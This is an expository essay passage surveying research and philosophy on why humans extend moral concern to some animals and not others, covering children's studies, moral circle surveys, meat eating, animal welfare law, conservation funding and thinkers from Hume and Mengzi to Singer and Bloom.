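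The study also provides some evidence for the experience account. Children with regular contact with dogs gave humans less priority over both dogs and pigs than other children did. One cagemate similarly changed how rats treated a whole strain, but here the effect crossed species. However, families that like animals are more likely to have dogs, and neither difference was statistically reliable in a smaller second experiment. In that experiment, 61 children and 64 adults said what a man who always does the right thing would do. The main difference between children and adults appeared again, so that difference isn't only a matter of personal taste.

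Wilks and colleagues found that children aged five to nine hardly favoured humans over dogs, although they did favour humans over pigs. Their preference for humans did not grow reliably with age. These results count against an innate and fully formed instinct to put humans first, which should be visible by age five. Wilks and colleagues conclude that adults' strong preference appears later and that people probably learn it from those around them, perhaps in adolescence, as they discover how society uses animals.

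A preference that appears late may still be unlearned, however. Puberty comes late without anyone teaching it, and the chick's unlearned attraction to a hen takes about a day to appear. A child's regard for dogs may also be learned, since a five-year-old in an American city has already spent years with friendly animals in books and cartoons. Adults' preference for humans is not fully formed in early childhood, but it is not clear that culture produces it. Wilks and colleagues accept that a weaker preference for humans may be unlearned.

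Comparisons between countries would help. Children in Poland also gave humans less priority than adults did, according to Caviola and colleagues, but Poland, Spain and the United States are culturally similar in many ways. In *When development constricts our moral circle*, Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) report evidence from a more varied set of countries, about duties between people. Children aged five to ten heard about a child who had fallen or was hungry, and said whether a parent, a friend or a stranger had to help. The youngest children in all five countries thought that everyone did. Older children in Germany and the United States thought that only parents did. Older children in India and Japan generally still thought that everyone did, and in Uganda they were more likely than younger ones to expect friends and strangers to help.

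Culture therefore seems to affect whether children keep or abandon a broad sense of duty. This counts against the idea that concern always begins with close relatives and has to be extended to others by reasoning. But the children were judging what other people ought to do. In sharing tests, by contrast, Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that children become more willing with age to give strangers valued things such as stickers.

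### Moral circles and a misread map

Other surveys let people rate many beings without having to choose between them. The best-known measure is the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston and colleagues introduced in *Moral Expansiveness* (2016). It lists 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, murderers, chimpanzees, fish, trees and coral reefs. People place each entity in the inner circle of their moral concern (3 points), the outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside altogether (0), for a total between 0 and 90.

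People with the same total score can differ greatly in how sharply they separate the beings they care about from the rest. Someone who puts 15 entities in the inner circle and 15 outside scores 45, as does someone who puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 on the fringes, with hardly any boundary between the two groups. Crimston and colleagues found that the total still predicted how much people volunteered and how willing they said they were to die to save others, even after allowing for empathy and other known influences.

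*Moral expansiveness around the world* (Kirkland et al., 2022) compared the size of people's moral circles, the range of beings they care about, across 36 countries. Circles were smaller where people trusted others less and where they perceived more economic inequality. Actual income inequality was unrelated to the size of the circle. Low trust may narrow people's concern, but these are correlations, and something else about a country could affect both. People in every country are equally related to a fish or a coral reef, so biological likeness can't explain why some people include more of nature in their circles than others do.

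Which beings people care about also varies with their political views. In one part of *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019), 131 Americans divided 100 "moral units" between 16 rings, which ran from immediate family at the centre, through all people and all mammals, to everything in existence. The more conservative people were, the larger the share they tended to give to humans, with a correlation of 0.32. When another 263 people could hand out as many units as they liked, the correlation was only 0.14.

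In this second version, liberals and conservatives did not differ reliably in the total they gave to humans. This is weak evidence that they care equally about people, because totals ranged from 10 to a 1 followed by 53 zeros, and a few enormous answers can dominate this kind of correlation. Waytz and colleagues found that removing the most extreme person made no difference, but other extreme participants may have had almost as much influence.

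The first group also clicked on the ring that best showed how far their moral circle extended, so a click on an outer ring also included all the rings inside it. The researchers made one heat map of the clicks for liberals and one for conservatives, and the liberals' clicks fell farther out. The maps later spread widely online as supposed proof that liberals care more about strangers, animals or even rocks than about their own families. The paper's caption made this misreading easier, because it describes the maps as showing the "highest moral allocation".

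One of the rings mentions paramecia and amoebae, so anyone who clicked there or farther out was including microbes, at least in principle. They may not have felt anything for an amoeba, since someone who wanted to include trees had to click on a ring that also included microbes.

Law, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, tested the popular reading of the maps. They used Crimston's scale with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and with 3,201 people from earlier online surveys. Dolan (2026), in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*, reports that liberals cared more than conservatives about distant beings, and no less about those close to them. The political differences were small, often accounting for 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in concern. A further 899 people also had to divide 100 points among different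 beings. Liberals gave somewhat less to their family and friends and more to plants and future generations, but every political group still gave most to those closest to them.

Some of these surveys listed artificial intelligence (AI) alongside animals, plants and other groups of people. Liberals and conservatives both cared far more about family and friends than about AI, and in the earlier online samples conservatives cared slightly more about AI than liberals did, according to Dolan. These ratings don't show whether people had in mind a machine that can feel or just a useful one.

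The way a survey asks its question affects the answers. People who rate beings one at a time can give a coral reef a high rating without lowering their sister's, but when they divide a fixed number of points, any points they give the reef are no longer available for her. Neither method requires them to give up money or time, and Law's team plans to test whether the pattern holds when choices involve a real sacrifice. Until then, where someone places pigs in a moral circle is at best a rough guide to how that person would treat a pig.

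The answers also don't show why people give them. One adult may save the human because he feels more for humans, another because she thinks it her duty, and a third because he would be ashamed to tell the victim's family that he had saved a dog. Wilks and colleagues chose their boat dilemmas partly because they wanted to measure moral status rather than affection. They point out that someone who loves animals and dislikes people might still feel uncomfortable about letting the person drown.

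## How people treat animals in farming, law and conservation

Farms, laws and conservation budgets show what people do for animals when they have to give something up, but they are weaker evidence of people's motives. Someone who buys bacon may feel nothing for pigs, feel something but avoid thinking about it, or never have considered the matter.

### How many animals people kill for food

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, nearly eleven for every person alive, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. The total rose about 1.85 per cent from the previous year, more than twice as fast as the human population. Most of the animals were chickens. The food news site Green Queen reports that about 2.8 billion pigs, sheep, goats and cattle were slaughtered in 2021. These counts leave out some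 deaths, such as those of male chicks in the egg industry, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

Official statistics record fish only by weight, so researchers estimate their number from the typical weight of each species. The British group Fishcount estimates that 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish were caught each year on average between 2000 and 2019. About half of them were made into fishmeal and oil. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 124 billion farmed fish were killed for food in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion.

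People kill far more fish than birds and far more birds than mammals. These totals don't show which animals people care about more, because differences in body size would produce the same order as a preference for animals that are more like humans. A beef carcass weighs more than a hundred times as much as a chicken, so a family that switches from beef to chicken causes many more deaths without caring any less about chickens.

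The 2.8 billion farmed mammals are more informative. Pigs and cattle have faces, cry out when hurt and look after their young, and many of them live in conditions that would distress most people who saw them. Most people still pay for this or put up with it. Decaeneus was right that humans farm other mammals by the billions, but that alone doesn't show that they do so "without minding much".

### The dog and the pig

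Dogs and pigs make a useful comparison because both last shared an ancestor with humans about 90 million years ago. No test ranks the two species' overall intelligence or capacity to suffer, but researchers haven't found a difference that would justify how differently people treat them. Candace Croney and Sarah Boysen trained four pigs to move a cursor on a screen by pushing a joystick with their snouts (*Acquisition of a Joystick-Operated Video Task by Pigs*, 2021).

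In most rich countries, someone who kept a pregnant dog for months in a cage too narrow to turn round in would risk prosecution. Farmers in much of the United States can legally keep pregnant pigs this way, partly because many states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws. If people's concern for animals followed actual kinship with humans or mental capacity, dogs and pigs would receive similar protection.

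A defender of the similarity account can reply that dogs seem more like us, and people do tend to rate pigs as less intelligent than dogs. On the cue account, dogs may instead give people more of the looks and gestures that prompt care. In *Who Turns to the Human?* (2021), Paula Pérez Fraga and colleagues gave pet pigs and pet dogs a box of food that wouldn't open. The dogs turned to the people nearby more than the pigs did, although both lived in family homes.

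Neither explanation fits South Korea easily. People there have long kept some dogs as pets and farmed others for meat, and both kinds had the same expressive faces. In January 2024, the National Assembly voted to ban the dog meat trade from 2027. By then pet dogs had become common and dog meat unpopular, though the dogs themselves had stayed much the same.

In *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* (2016), Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan told people that a pig, a tapir or an invented animal was intelligent. This raised the moral standing that people gave the tapir and the invented animal, but not the pig. In another experiment, people predicted that learning about pigs' intelligence would increase concern for pigs. When people actually learned about it, their concern stayed low. They seem to have accepted that intelligence matters and made an exception for an animal they ate.

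### How eating animals affects beliefs about their minds

An animal's place on the menu can affect beliefs about its feelings even when the person judging doesn't eat it. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, of animals, had 80 Americans read about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea, a country none of them had visited. There were four versions of the text:

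| What participants read | An animal or food? | Who or what killed it? |
|---|---|---|
| A plain description of the animal | Animal | Nothing |
| Storms often knock it out of trees and kill it | Animal | Storms |
| Local people eat the ones that storms have killed | Food | Storms |
| Local people commonly eat it | Food | Hunters |

Participants who read either of the last two versions thought the kangaroo would suffer less if someone harmed it. It made no difference whether hunters or storms had killed the kangaroo, and its death alone had no effect either. The food label affected moral concern mainly through these beliefs about suffering. The label's overall effect on concern was weak enough that it could have been due to chance (p ≈ 0.10).

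Bratanova and colleagues suggest that the food label works by shifting attention to flavour and tenderness, because the participants did not eat tree kangaroos and so had no reason to feel guilty about them. But most participants presumably ate other animals, and the text could have triggered a general habit of defending meat.

Personal involvement in eating meat also seems to affect how people regard animals. *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010) found that people who had just eaten dried beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals than people who had eaten nuts. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) then tested whether merely expecting to eat meat would have an effect. In this study, 120 Australian students rated the mental capacities of a cow or a sheep from 1 to 7. Later they wrote an essay on how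 meat gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in view. Some expected to taste the meat and the rest expected an apple. All of them then rated the other animal, whose meat was on the table.

The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among students who expected to eat meat, but barely changed, from 4.40 to 4.38, among those who expected an apple. Everyone had written the same essay, so thinking about slaughter can't explain the difference. The prospect of eating the animal apparently lowered the meat group's opinion of its mind. Still, "denial" is a strong word for a drop of about a quarter of a point. The average also covered 18 capacities, including reasoning and imagination, so it doesn't show how far the students changed their minds about whether a cow feels pain.

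Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated two of Bastian's studies with 959 American meat eaters, and both results held up. In one, people credited an animal going to slaughter with slightly less mind than one that would go on grazing (4.66 against 4.81). People always rated the grazing animal first in both the original study and the repeat, so some of the drop might come from rating a second animal. The apple group's ratings stayed steady, which makes this less likely. Jacobs and colleagues didn't repeat the roast meat experiment, which is the best evidence that people lower their ratings because they want to eat the animal.

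If people deny that animals have minds to relieve a conflict between loving animals and eating them, those who care most about animals should do it most. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024) tested this in *Meating of the Minds*. In the first of their two studies, people who identified more strongly with animals did not lower their ratings of animals' minds more than others did after a reminder of slaughter. Tan and colleagues conclude from both studies that people more committed to eating meat do lower their ratings more, but in the first study the overall measure of commitment made no reliable difference. People evidently adjust their beliefs about animals to suit their diets, but it is less clear that guilt is the cause.

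The wish to eat meat can't fully explain why people rank some animals above others. In *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern Towards a Broad Range of Animal Categories*, a study by Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues, vegetarians and vegans credited most kinds of animal with more mind than meat eaters did. Yet both groups rated some animals lower than others, including those most distantly related to humans.

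These experiments make it harder to attribute the pig's treatment to its lack of likeness to us. *When closing the human animal divide expands Moral concern* (Bastian and Loughnan, 2012) cites evidence that using animals for food makes them seem less human-like. People may therefore see less of themselves in a pig than in a dog partly because they eat pigs.

Lucius Caviola, Jeff Sebo and Jonathan Birch apply this evidence to machines in *What Will Society Think about AI Consciousness?* (2025). They expect appearance, social bonds and economic interests to influence which AI systems people regard as conscious, as they do with animals. People might then attribute feelings more readily to a friendly AI companion than to an industrial system, whatever the evidence about either.

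### Absent compassion and avoided compassion

Compassion is absent when someone sees an animal suffering, could help without giving anything up, and still doesn't mind. People can also avoid compassion by keeping the suffering out of sight, or suppress it by deciding that the animal hardly feels anything. A shopper in any of these states may buy the same bacon, so sales figures can't show which state the shopper is in, but experiments that put the animal back in view can.

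In *Meat Eaters by Dissociation* (2016), Jonas Kunst and Sigrid Hohle found that people felt more empathy and disgust, and were less willing to eat a roast pig, when its head was still on. Replacing "pork" and "beef" on a menu with "pig" and "cow" had a similar effect. If these people had been indifferent to pigs, a reminder that pork comes from a pig shouldn't have put them off. The head is also a physical cue that can trigger empathy, although some of the reaction may have been disgust at a carcass rather than pity for the animal.

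People can avoid such reminders. In *Are Consumers Wilfully Ignorant about Animal Welfare?* (2017), Eryn Bell and colleagues let Americans choose to see either a blank screen or a picture of how farmers house pregnant sows. About a third chose the blank screen. They may have wanted to avoid guilt, or they may not have been interested.

Slaughterhouse workers can't avoid seeing animals killed. Jessica Slade and Emma Alleyne, in *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment* (2023), reviewed studies that found more depression and anxiety among these workers than in comparison groups. Killing animals may be part of the reason, but the work is also dangerous and badly paid.

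People who suppress their compassion for animals may eventually stop feeling it. Bastian and colleagues acknowledge that many people feel no conflict about eating steak, and suggest that years of resolving the conflict might gradually remove it. They also think such conflicts are rare with prawns, which people credit with little mind. People who are indifferent to fish and prawns may therefore have almost no compassion for them to suppress, while indifference to pigs seems more like a way of avoiding compassion.

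If a pig's head or a picture of a sow can still arouse concern, the instinct does extend to pigs, but it is too weak to outweigh convenience and the taste of pork. That would undermine Decaeneus's explanation of how people treat pigs, though the pigs would be no better off.

### Octopuses, crabs and lobsters in British law

In 2021, the British government introduced a bill to recognise animals as sentient, meaning able to feel. It covered only vertebrates at first. The government had also asked a team under Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, to examine the evidence of sentience in octopuses and their relatives, and in crabs, lobsters and shrimps.

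*Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch et al., 2021) graded the evidence from more than 300 scientific studies against eight criteria. Four concerned the nervous system: pain receptors, brain regions that combine information, connections between the two, and responses that change under anaesthetics or painkillers. The other four concerned behaviour, such as tending a wound, weighing the risk of injury against a reward, learning to avoid harm, and seeking pain relief when injured. In one experiment, Robyn Crook found that octopuses avoided a chamber where she had injected them with acid and preferred one where she had numbed the wound.

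Birch and colleagues had high confidence that octopuses met seven of the criteria and that true crabs met five. Lobsters and shrimps met fewer, mainly because scientists had studied them less. The team recommended protecting all these animals, since the gaps in the evidence didn't match any known difference in their capacity to feel. The government amended its bill, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act became law in April 2022.

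Argument seems to have determined which animals the law covers. The Act includes every species of shrimp, although few people find shrimps appealing and most have probably never thought about their feelings. The review dealt almost entirely with the probability that an animal can feel, which is p in the earlier formula, concern = p × w. Several of its criteria concern structures and behaviour that accompany pain in mammals, but the review used this likeness only as evidence of feeling, not as a reason to give that feeling more weight.

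Sympathy may still have prompted the question. The campaign group Crustacean Compassion had spent years publicising how cooks boil lobsters alive, and *My Octopus Teacher*, a film about a diver's friendship with an octopus, had won an Oscar a few months before the review appeared. Also, evidence that lobsters feel pain only moves people who already think pain matters.

The Act is weak evidence of generosity because it required almost nothing of anyone. It set up a committee to report on whether ministers consider animals' welfare when they make policy, but it did not ban boiling lobsters alive. The government did not state that boiling these animals alive was unacceptable until December 2025, when its welfare strategy for England also promised guidance on how to kill them. Switzerland has required cooks to stun lobsters before boiling them since 2018.

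### Which species attract conservation money

Conservation is a more expensive way to protect animals that differ from us. *Limited and Biased Global Conservation Funding Means Most Threatened Species Remain Unsupported* (2025), by Benoit Guénard and colleagues, examined about 14,600 conservation projects from a 25-year period. About 83 per cent of the money went to vertebrates. Invertebrates and plants each received 6.6 per cent, though invertebrates make up most animal species. Nearly a third of the money went to species in no immediate danger of extinction, while only about 6 per cent of threatened species received any.

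In *Towards a Taxonomically Unbiased European Union Biodiversity Strategy for 2030* (2020), Stefano Mammola and colleagues found that birds and mammals together received 75 per cent of the money in a large European programme for animals. Kinship can't explain why funders favour birds, which are no more closely related to us than lizards and snakes are. A species' popularity predicted its funding better than either its extinction risk or its body size did.

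Cues may partly explain why some animals are more popular than others. Robert Smith and colleagues found in *Identifying Cinderella Species* (2012) that international charities relied on only about 80 mammal species for their campaigns, and that these tended to be large and to have forward-facing eyes. In *Human Preferences for Species Conservation* (2017), Agathe Colléony and colleagues found that people sponsoring animals at a Paris zoo were influenced by an animal's charisma but not by its risk of extinction. Charities also know which pictures raise money, so they make already popular animals even more familiar.

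Saving a species can mean killing individual animals, so conservation isn't always compassion. On the island of South Georgia, conservationists dropped poison from helicopters to wipe out rats that were eating seabirds' eggs and chicks, and in 2018 they declared the island rat-free. They killed mammals to save colonies of birds, which are much less like us, and they could have wanted the colonies to survive without feeling anything for any one bird.

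### What people vote for

Ballots allow people to protect farm animals without acting alone, since a new law binds everyone. Voters have supported some measures and firmly rejected others:

| Place and date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | Enough room for hens, pregnant sows and veal calves to turn round | 63% for |
| Massachusetts, 2016 | More room for the same animals, and a ban on selling products that fall short | 78% for |
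| California, 2018 (Proposition 12) | Minimum space for the same animals, and a ban on selling products that fall short | 63% for |
| Basel-Stadt, Switzerland, February 2022 | Rights to life and to bodily and mental integrity for other primates | 75% against |
| Switzerland, September 2022 | An end to factory farming within 25 years | 63% against |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | A ban on large livestock farms | 85% against |
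| Denver, Colorado, 2024 | A ban on slaughterhouses | 64% against |

Voters in these places were willing to give animals more space, but not to shut down farms or slaughterhouses. The Swiss result is less harsh than it looks, because Switzerland had banned battery cages for hens from 1992, a generation before Californians voted on whether to outlaw such conditions. Opponents of the Swiss proposal argued that the country's law was already strict and that food would cost more.

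The two votes in Basel-Stadt are a small test of the similarity account. In February 2022, voters there rejected rights for primates, our closest relatives, by three to one. Seven months later, Basel-Stadt was the only canton to support an end to factory farming, which mainly affects chickens, pigs and cattle. The proposals differed too much for a direct comparison, since one would have created rights and the other would have set welfare standards, but likeness to humans didn't guarantee support.

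Law-making in the European Union has been slower. In 2021, after a petition with 1.4 million signatures, the European Commission promised to propose an end to cages by the close of 2023. It missed that deadline, as G4Food's *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini* recounts, and in July 2026 it adopted a strategy that set new deadlines of the end of 2026 for a proposal on hens and the second quarter of 2027 for one on pigs. In November, Harvey (2026) reported in *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming* that a ban for hens was coming.

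The leaked draft would give existing producers 12 years to change, possibly until 2040, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*. The Commission was due to present the proposal on 9 December 2026, and the European Parliament and member states would then have to agree to it. Britain has proposed a 2032 deadline for its hens but hasn't yet confirmed it. Both the EU strategy and the leaked draft put hens before pigs, although pigs are much closer to us. Producers have already moved most European hens out of cages, so the hen reform is probably the easiest part.

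### Price, habit, distance and law

Perhaps people treat farm animals badly because kinder treatment costs too much. In *Proposition 12 Pork Retail Price Impacts on California Consumers* (2024), Hannah Hawkins and colleagues estimated that Californians paid about 20 per cent more for the pork cuts the law covers after it took full effect. That increase is enough to matter to a poor household.

The cost for hens is much smaller. The leaked EU draft puts it at about 0.3 euro cents extra an egg, including 0.1 for ending the killing of male chicks. A commercial hen lays about 266 eggs a year, so at the remaining 0.2 cents an egg, getting her out of a cage would cost about 53 cents a year. If the Commission averaged the cost over all eggs, including those from the 65.5 per cent of hens that already live outside cages, the figure for each caged hen would be nearer €1.50. Yet 135 million hens were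 in enriched cages in 2025, each with little more space than a sheet of A4 paper. Price alone can't explain this unless most buyers put a very low value on a hen's comfort.

However, many buyers don't know what they are paying for. The code stamped on a European egg shows how the hen lived, but a jar of mayonnaise doesn't have to show this. Some buyers may also think that their own purchase makes no difference. In 2008, most California voters supported more room for hens when only a small share of the eggs people bought there were cage-free. Andrew Paul and colleagues reproduced this gap between votes and purchases in a laboratory in *An Experiment on the Vote-Buy Gap with Application to Cage-Free Eggs* (2019). People who buy the cheaper eggs may still have some compassion for hens, and a law lets them act on it knowing that everyone else will pay too.

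Habit and convenience can change what people eat without changing how they feel about animals. In *Impact of Increasing Vegetarian Availability on Meal Selection and Sales in Cafeterias* (2019), Emma Garnett and colleagues found that increasing the share of vegetarian dishes in university cafeterias from a quarter to a half raised vegetarian sales by between 41 and 79 per cent. The extra sales don't necessarily mean that diners had become fonder of cows, or that they had been indifferent to them when they chose beef.

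Distance from the animals probably matters too. *From the President's garden to the factory cage*, an opinion piece by an animal advocate in The Brussels Times, contrasts the hens that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen keeps in her garden with the millions of caged hens that nobody sees. Both groups are equally related to humans and equally able to feel, but people know hers as individuals.

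Physical distance does not fully explain how people treat farm animals, because even people who see the animals every day differ in how attached they become. Rhoda Wilkie interviewed people who worked with livestock in north-east Scotland for *Livestock/Deadstock* (2010). Those who bred animals and knew them individually were often attached to them, while those who fattened large numbers for slaughter tended to stay emotionally detached. Some farmers made a pet of one animal and sent the rest of the herd to market.

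## Whether concern for very different beings comes from sympathy or from reasoning

A farmer who keeps one lamb as a pet and sends the rest to market might come to spare the others because he had grown fond of them too, or because he could find no good reason to treat them worse. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether sympathy or reasoning extends people's concern to beings they don't already care about. Their arguments depend on claims about human psychology, some of which researchers have since tested.

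### Hume on sympathy and its correction

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave an early version of the similarity account. He explains in *Of the love of fame*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), how a feeling passes from one person to another. An observer sees signs of a feeling, such as a sorrowful face, and forms an idea of that feeling. Hume thought an idea was a fainter copy of an experience, so an idea of sorrow that becomes vivid enough turns into sorrow. The vividness comes from the observer's constant and lively sense of himself. It spreads to his idea of another person's feeling most easily when that person resembles him, and also when that person is nearby, a blood relative or someone he knows well.

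Millidge's modern theory, in which one's own pain spills over to similar situations, resembles this idea. But Hume also treated nearness and acquaintance as separate influences. He observed that men of good family who lose their money often prefer to do humble work among strangers. At home, the people who look down on them are both neighbours and relatives. After they move, their relatives are far away and their neighbours are strangers, so the contempt of both hurts less.

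Vitz (2002), in *Hume and the Limits of Benevolence*, argues that Hume thought benevolence could extend to any conscious, thinking being, including animals, but would usually be weaker towards those with no connection to us. Some readers have taken Hume to mean that people are kind only to family, friends and fellow citizens, but he said that he would run to help a stranger asleep in a field if horses were about to trample him. He denied only that people love mankind "merely as such", that is, that they love others just for being human.

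Hume also gave the example of two merchants in different parts of the world who become business partners. Each wishes the other well because they gain and lose together, even if nothing else connects them. The experiments from Hackel's group support this, since people became kinder to a cartoon character after they had gained from its happiness.

In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume argues that moral approval comes from sympathy, although sympathy weakens with distance and people admire the same good qualities in China as in England. He explains that people correct for their own position when they judge character. A master may feel more affection for a faithful servant than for Marcus Brutus, the Roman who helped to kill Caesar, without thinking the servant the better man. Because people's positions differ, they could hardly discuss anyone's character without a shared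 standpoint. They reach one by sympathising with those who deal with the person they are judging.

Hume did not expect the general point of view to change people's feelings very much. He thought that when feelings are stubborn, people correct only their language, and that they seldom love anything distant that brings them no benefit. This fits shoppers who agree that pigs matter but keep buying bacon. Prinz calls the general point of view "bad psychology" because people rarely adopt it. That criticism is stronger against the claim that people feel impartially than against the claim that they sometimes judge impartially.

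Hume's explanation is also difficult to apply to animals. He holds that people correct their judgements because they have to talk to others who see things differently. Animals cannot dispute people's views of them, so they would benefit from this pressure only if other people argued on their behalf.

In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind to resist people or make people fear their resentment. He thought that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that the rules of justice would not apply to them, so they would have to rely on human kindness. The creatures are both different from humans and much weaker, which is the combination that Decaeneus worried about.

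### Rousseau's kings and Mengzi's ox

In *Emile* (1762), his account of an imaginary boy's education, Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that people pity others only for misfortunes they think could happen to themselves. He said that kings have no pity for their subjects because they never expect to be ordinary men, and that the rich are hard on the poor because they don't fear becoming poor. So he wanted Emile to learn that misfortune can happen to anyone.

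This is not strictly true, because people can feel concern for beings they never expect to become. In Batson's experiment, students felt more concern for a dog and for a small child than for a fellow student with the same injury. Rousseau's claim about the rich is also doubtful. In *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (2015), Martin Korndörfer and colleagues analysed large surveys from several countries and found that people of higher social class tended to give and volunteer more, though those people could have had motives other than pity.

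In his earlier *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Rousseau described pity as less calculating, a natural feeling that comes before all reflection and that even animals sometimes show. He thought reasoning could weaken it. A philosopher who hears someone being murdered under his window can cover his ears and argue himself out of feeling any need to help.

Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, also thought compassion came before reasoning. He said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, without thinking of reward or reputation. He then tried to get a cruel ruler to build on this feeling.

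King Xuan of Qi saw a man leading an ox past his hall to be killed for a ritual. He could not bear its frightened look, which reminded him of an innocent person going to execution, so he told the man to use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was saving money. Mengzi said the king made the switch because he had seen the ox but not the sheep. He told the king that anyone who could feel for an ox was able to care for his own people, and urged him to extend the same kindness to them.

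The king's pity followed a visible sign of fear, as the cue account predicts. A simple rule of likeness does not fit the story well, because the king's subjects resembled him more than the ox did. The same king had killed people in the neighbouring state of Yan after they welcomed his army with food. Mengzi did not ask him to spare the sheep as well, and even advised gentlemen to stay away from the kitchen so that the suffering of animals killed for meat would not affect them too much.

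The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, contrasts the Golden Rule, which starts from concern for oneself, with Mengzi's method, which starts from concern for somebody else. Someone who follows the Golden Rule reasons, "In her situation I would want help, so I will help her." Someone who follows Mengzi reasons, "I want my own child to be safe, and that child is like mine in the ways that matter, so I want her to be safe too."

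The difference matters most for beings unlike us. Schwitzgebel asks what treat you would want if you were a prize-winning poodle, and suggests there may be no answer, whereas it is easier to find out what poodles like. Under Mengzi's method, a new being has to resemble someone a person already cares about, but it need not resemble her. A dog lover could extend her concern to pigs because they are like dogs, and then to rats because they are like pigs. After enough steps, she might care about a being that has very little in common with her.

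However, someone who eats pork has a motive to find a difference between dogs and pigs so that she needn't extend her concern from one to the other. A person can also become consistent by caring less, a point Schwitzgebel credits to Bryan Van Norden, a scholar of Mengzi. For example, King Xuan could have treated the ox and the sheep alike by letting both die.

Schwitzgebel and his collaborators tested 90 written arguments for charitable giving on online participants, who could then donate part of a surprise bonus. In one argument, readers learned that $25 could prevent someone in a poor country from going blind, then had to consider how much they would pay to save their own child from blindness. People gave an average of $3.86 out of $10 after the six arguments that extended concern in this way, and $3.38 after the others. Eight arguments that involved taking another perspective did no better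 than the rest.

This is only weak evidence that Mengzi's method works better. A coder picked out the six arguments after the experiment, and those arguments may have had something else in common, such as a focus on children.

### Darwin and Singer on the widening circle

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin attributed concern for distant beings to both sympathy and reasoning. As small tribes joined into larger communities, each person would see by "the simplest reason" that he should extend his social instincts and sympathies to the whole nation, including people he had never met. Only an artificial barrier would then keep his sympathies from reaching people of other nations and races, though Darwin admitted that differences in appearance and habits could delay this for a long time. He thought sympathy for animals came last, and that it would begin with a few people and spread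 through teaching and example.

History does not follow this order closely. The Indian emperor Ashoka restricted the killing of animals in the third century BC, about two thousand years before most countries abolished slavery. Darwin's claim that "savages" felt nothing for animals except their pets was also a Victorian prejudice. Children do not necessarily start with a narrow circle either, since the youngest children Marshall and colleagues questioned thought everyone had a duty to help.

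The philosopher Peter Singer gave reason a larger role in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He accepted that evolution made people favour their relatives, those who return favours and their own group. But he argued that people who live together also have to justify their conduct to one another, and "it benefits me" will not persuade anybody else. Someone who accepts that his own interests don't count for more just because they are his can then see that his group is only one among many. He needs a reason to put it first, and later a reason to put his species first. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on can't tell in advance how far it will take them.

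Singer's argument depends on people finding no good reason to stop extending concern to other beings. Many of Caviola's participants had one, since they thought every species should put its own members first. This principle treats all species alike, so the demand for a rule that others could also accept does not exclude it. To reach his conclusion, Singer must also claim that equal suffering matters equally, whoever is judging it.

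Reasoning must also affect what people do. Schwitzgebel points out that professors of ethics seem to behave only about as well as other professors. But in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer studied students in large philosophy classes who read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism. Half of them also saw a film with scenes from factory farms. Meat's share of the students' larger campus food purchases fell from 51 to 42 per cent, while it stayed the same in a comparison group.

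The film made no detectable difference, so students apparently didn't need to see suffering animals to change what they bought. But the researchers had purchase records for only 113 of the students who took the classes, too few to rule out a modest effect of the film. The discussions may also have worked partly through social pressure. Even if the argument itself changed what students bought, it would have persuaded only those who already cared to some extent whether animals suffer.

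### The case against empathy

Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom think empathy is a poor basis for extending concern. Prinz thinks empathy is biased by nature because it probably serves to align the feelings of people who are close to each other. He also argues that moral judgement doesn't need empathy, since people condemn tax evasion without imagining anyone's distress, and victims of theft are outraged without empathising with themselves.

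Instead of empathy, Prinz would rely on emotions directed at kinds of action, such as anger at injustice, and on concern for people in need. Concern need not match what the other person feels. Someone watching a drug addict enjoy a dose might share the pleasure through empathy, but would worry out of concern. Prinz therefore thinks concern depends less than empathy does on how similar or near the other person is.

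In *Against Empathy* (2016), Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out only a few people. He argues that it cannot take account of large numbers, and that anger on behalf of a victim can lead to violence against others. He recommends compassion guided by reason. Singer agrees in *Baby seals, vaccine refuseniks and the trouble with empathy*, and applies the argument to animals. Baby seals with big round eyes arouse more empathy than chickens, although people inflict far more suffering on chickens, and fish arouse very little because they can't scream.

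Singer describes one of Bloom's examples of compassion without empathy, the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard. When Ricard meditated on compassion in a brain scanner, the areas that normally respond when people share another's pain showed little activity. He found compassion warm and empathy draining. One monk with years of training is not much evidence about ordinary people, but his case may show that compassion and empathy can be separated.

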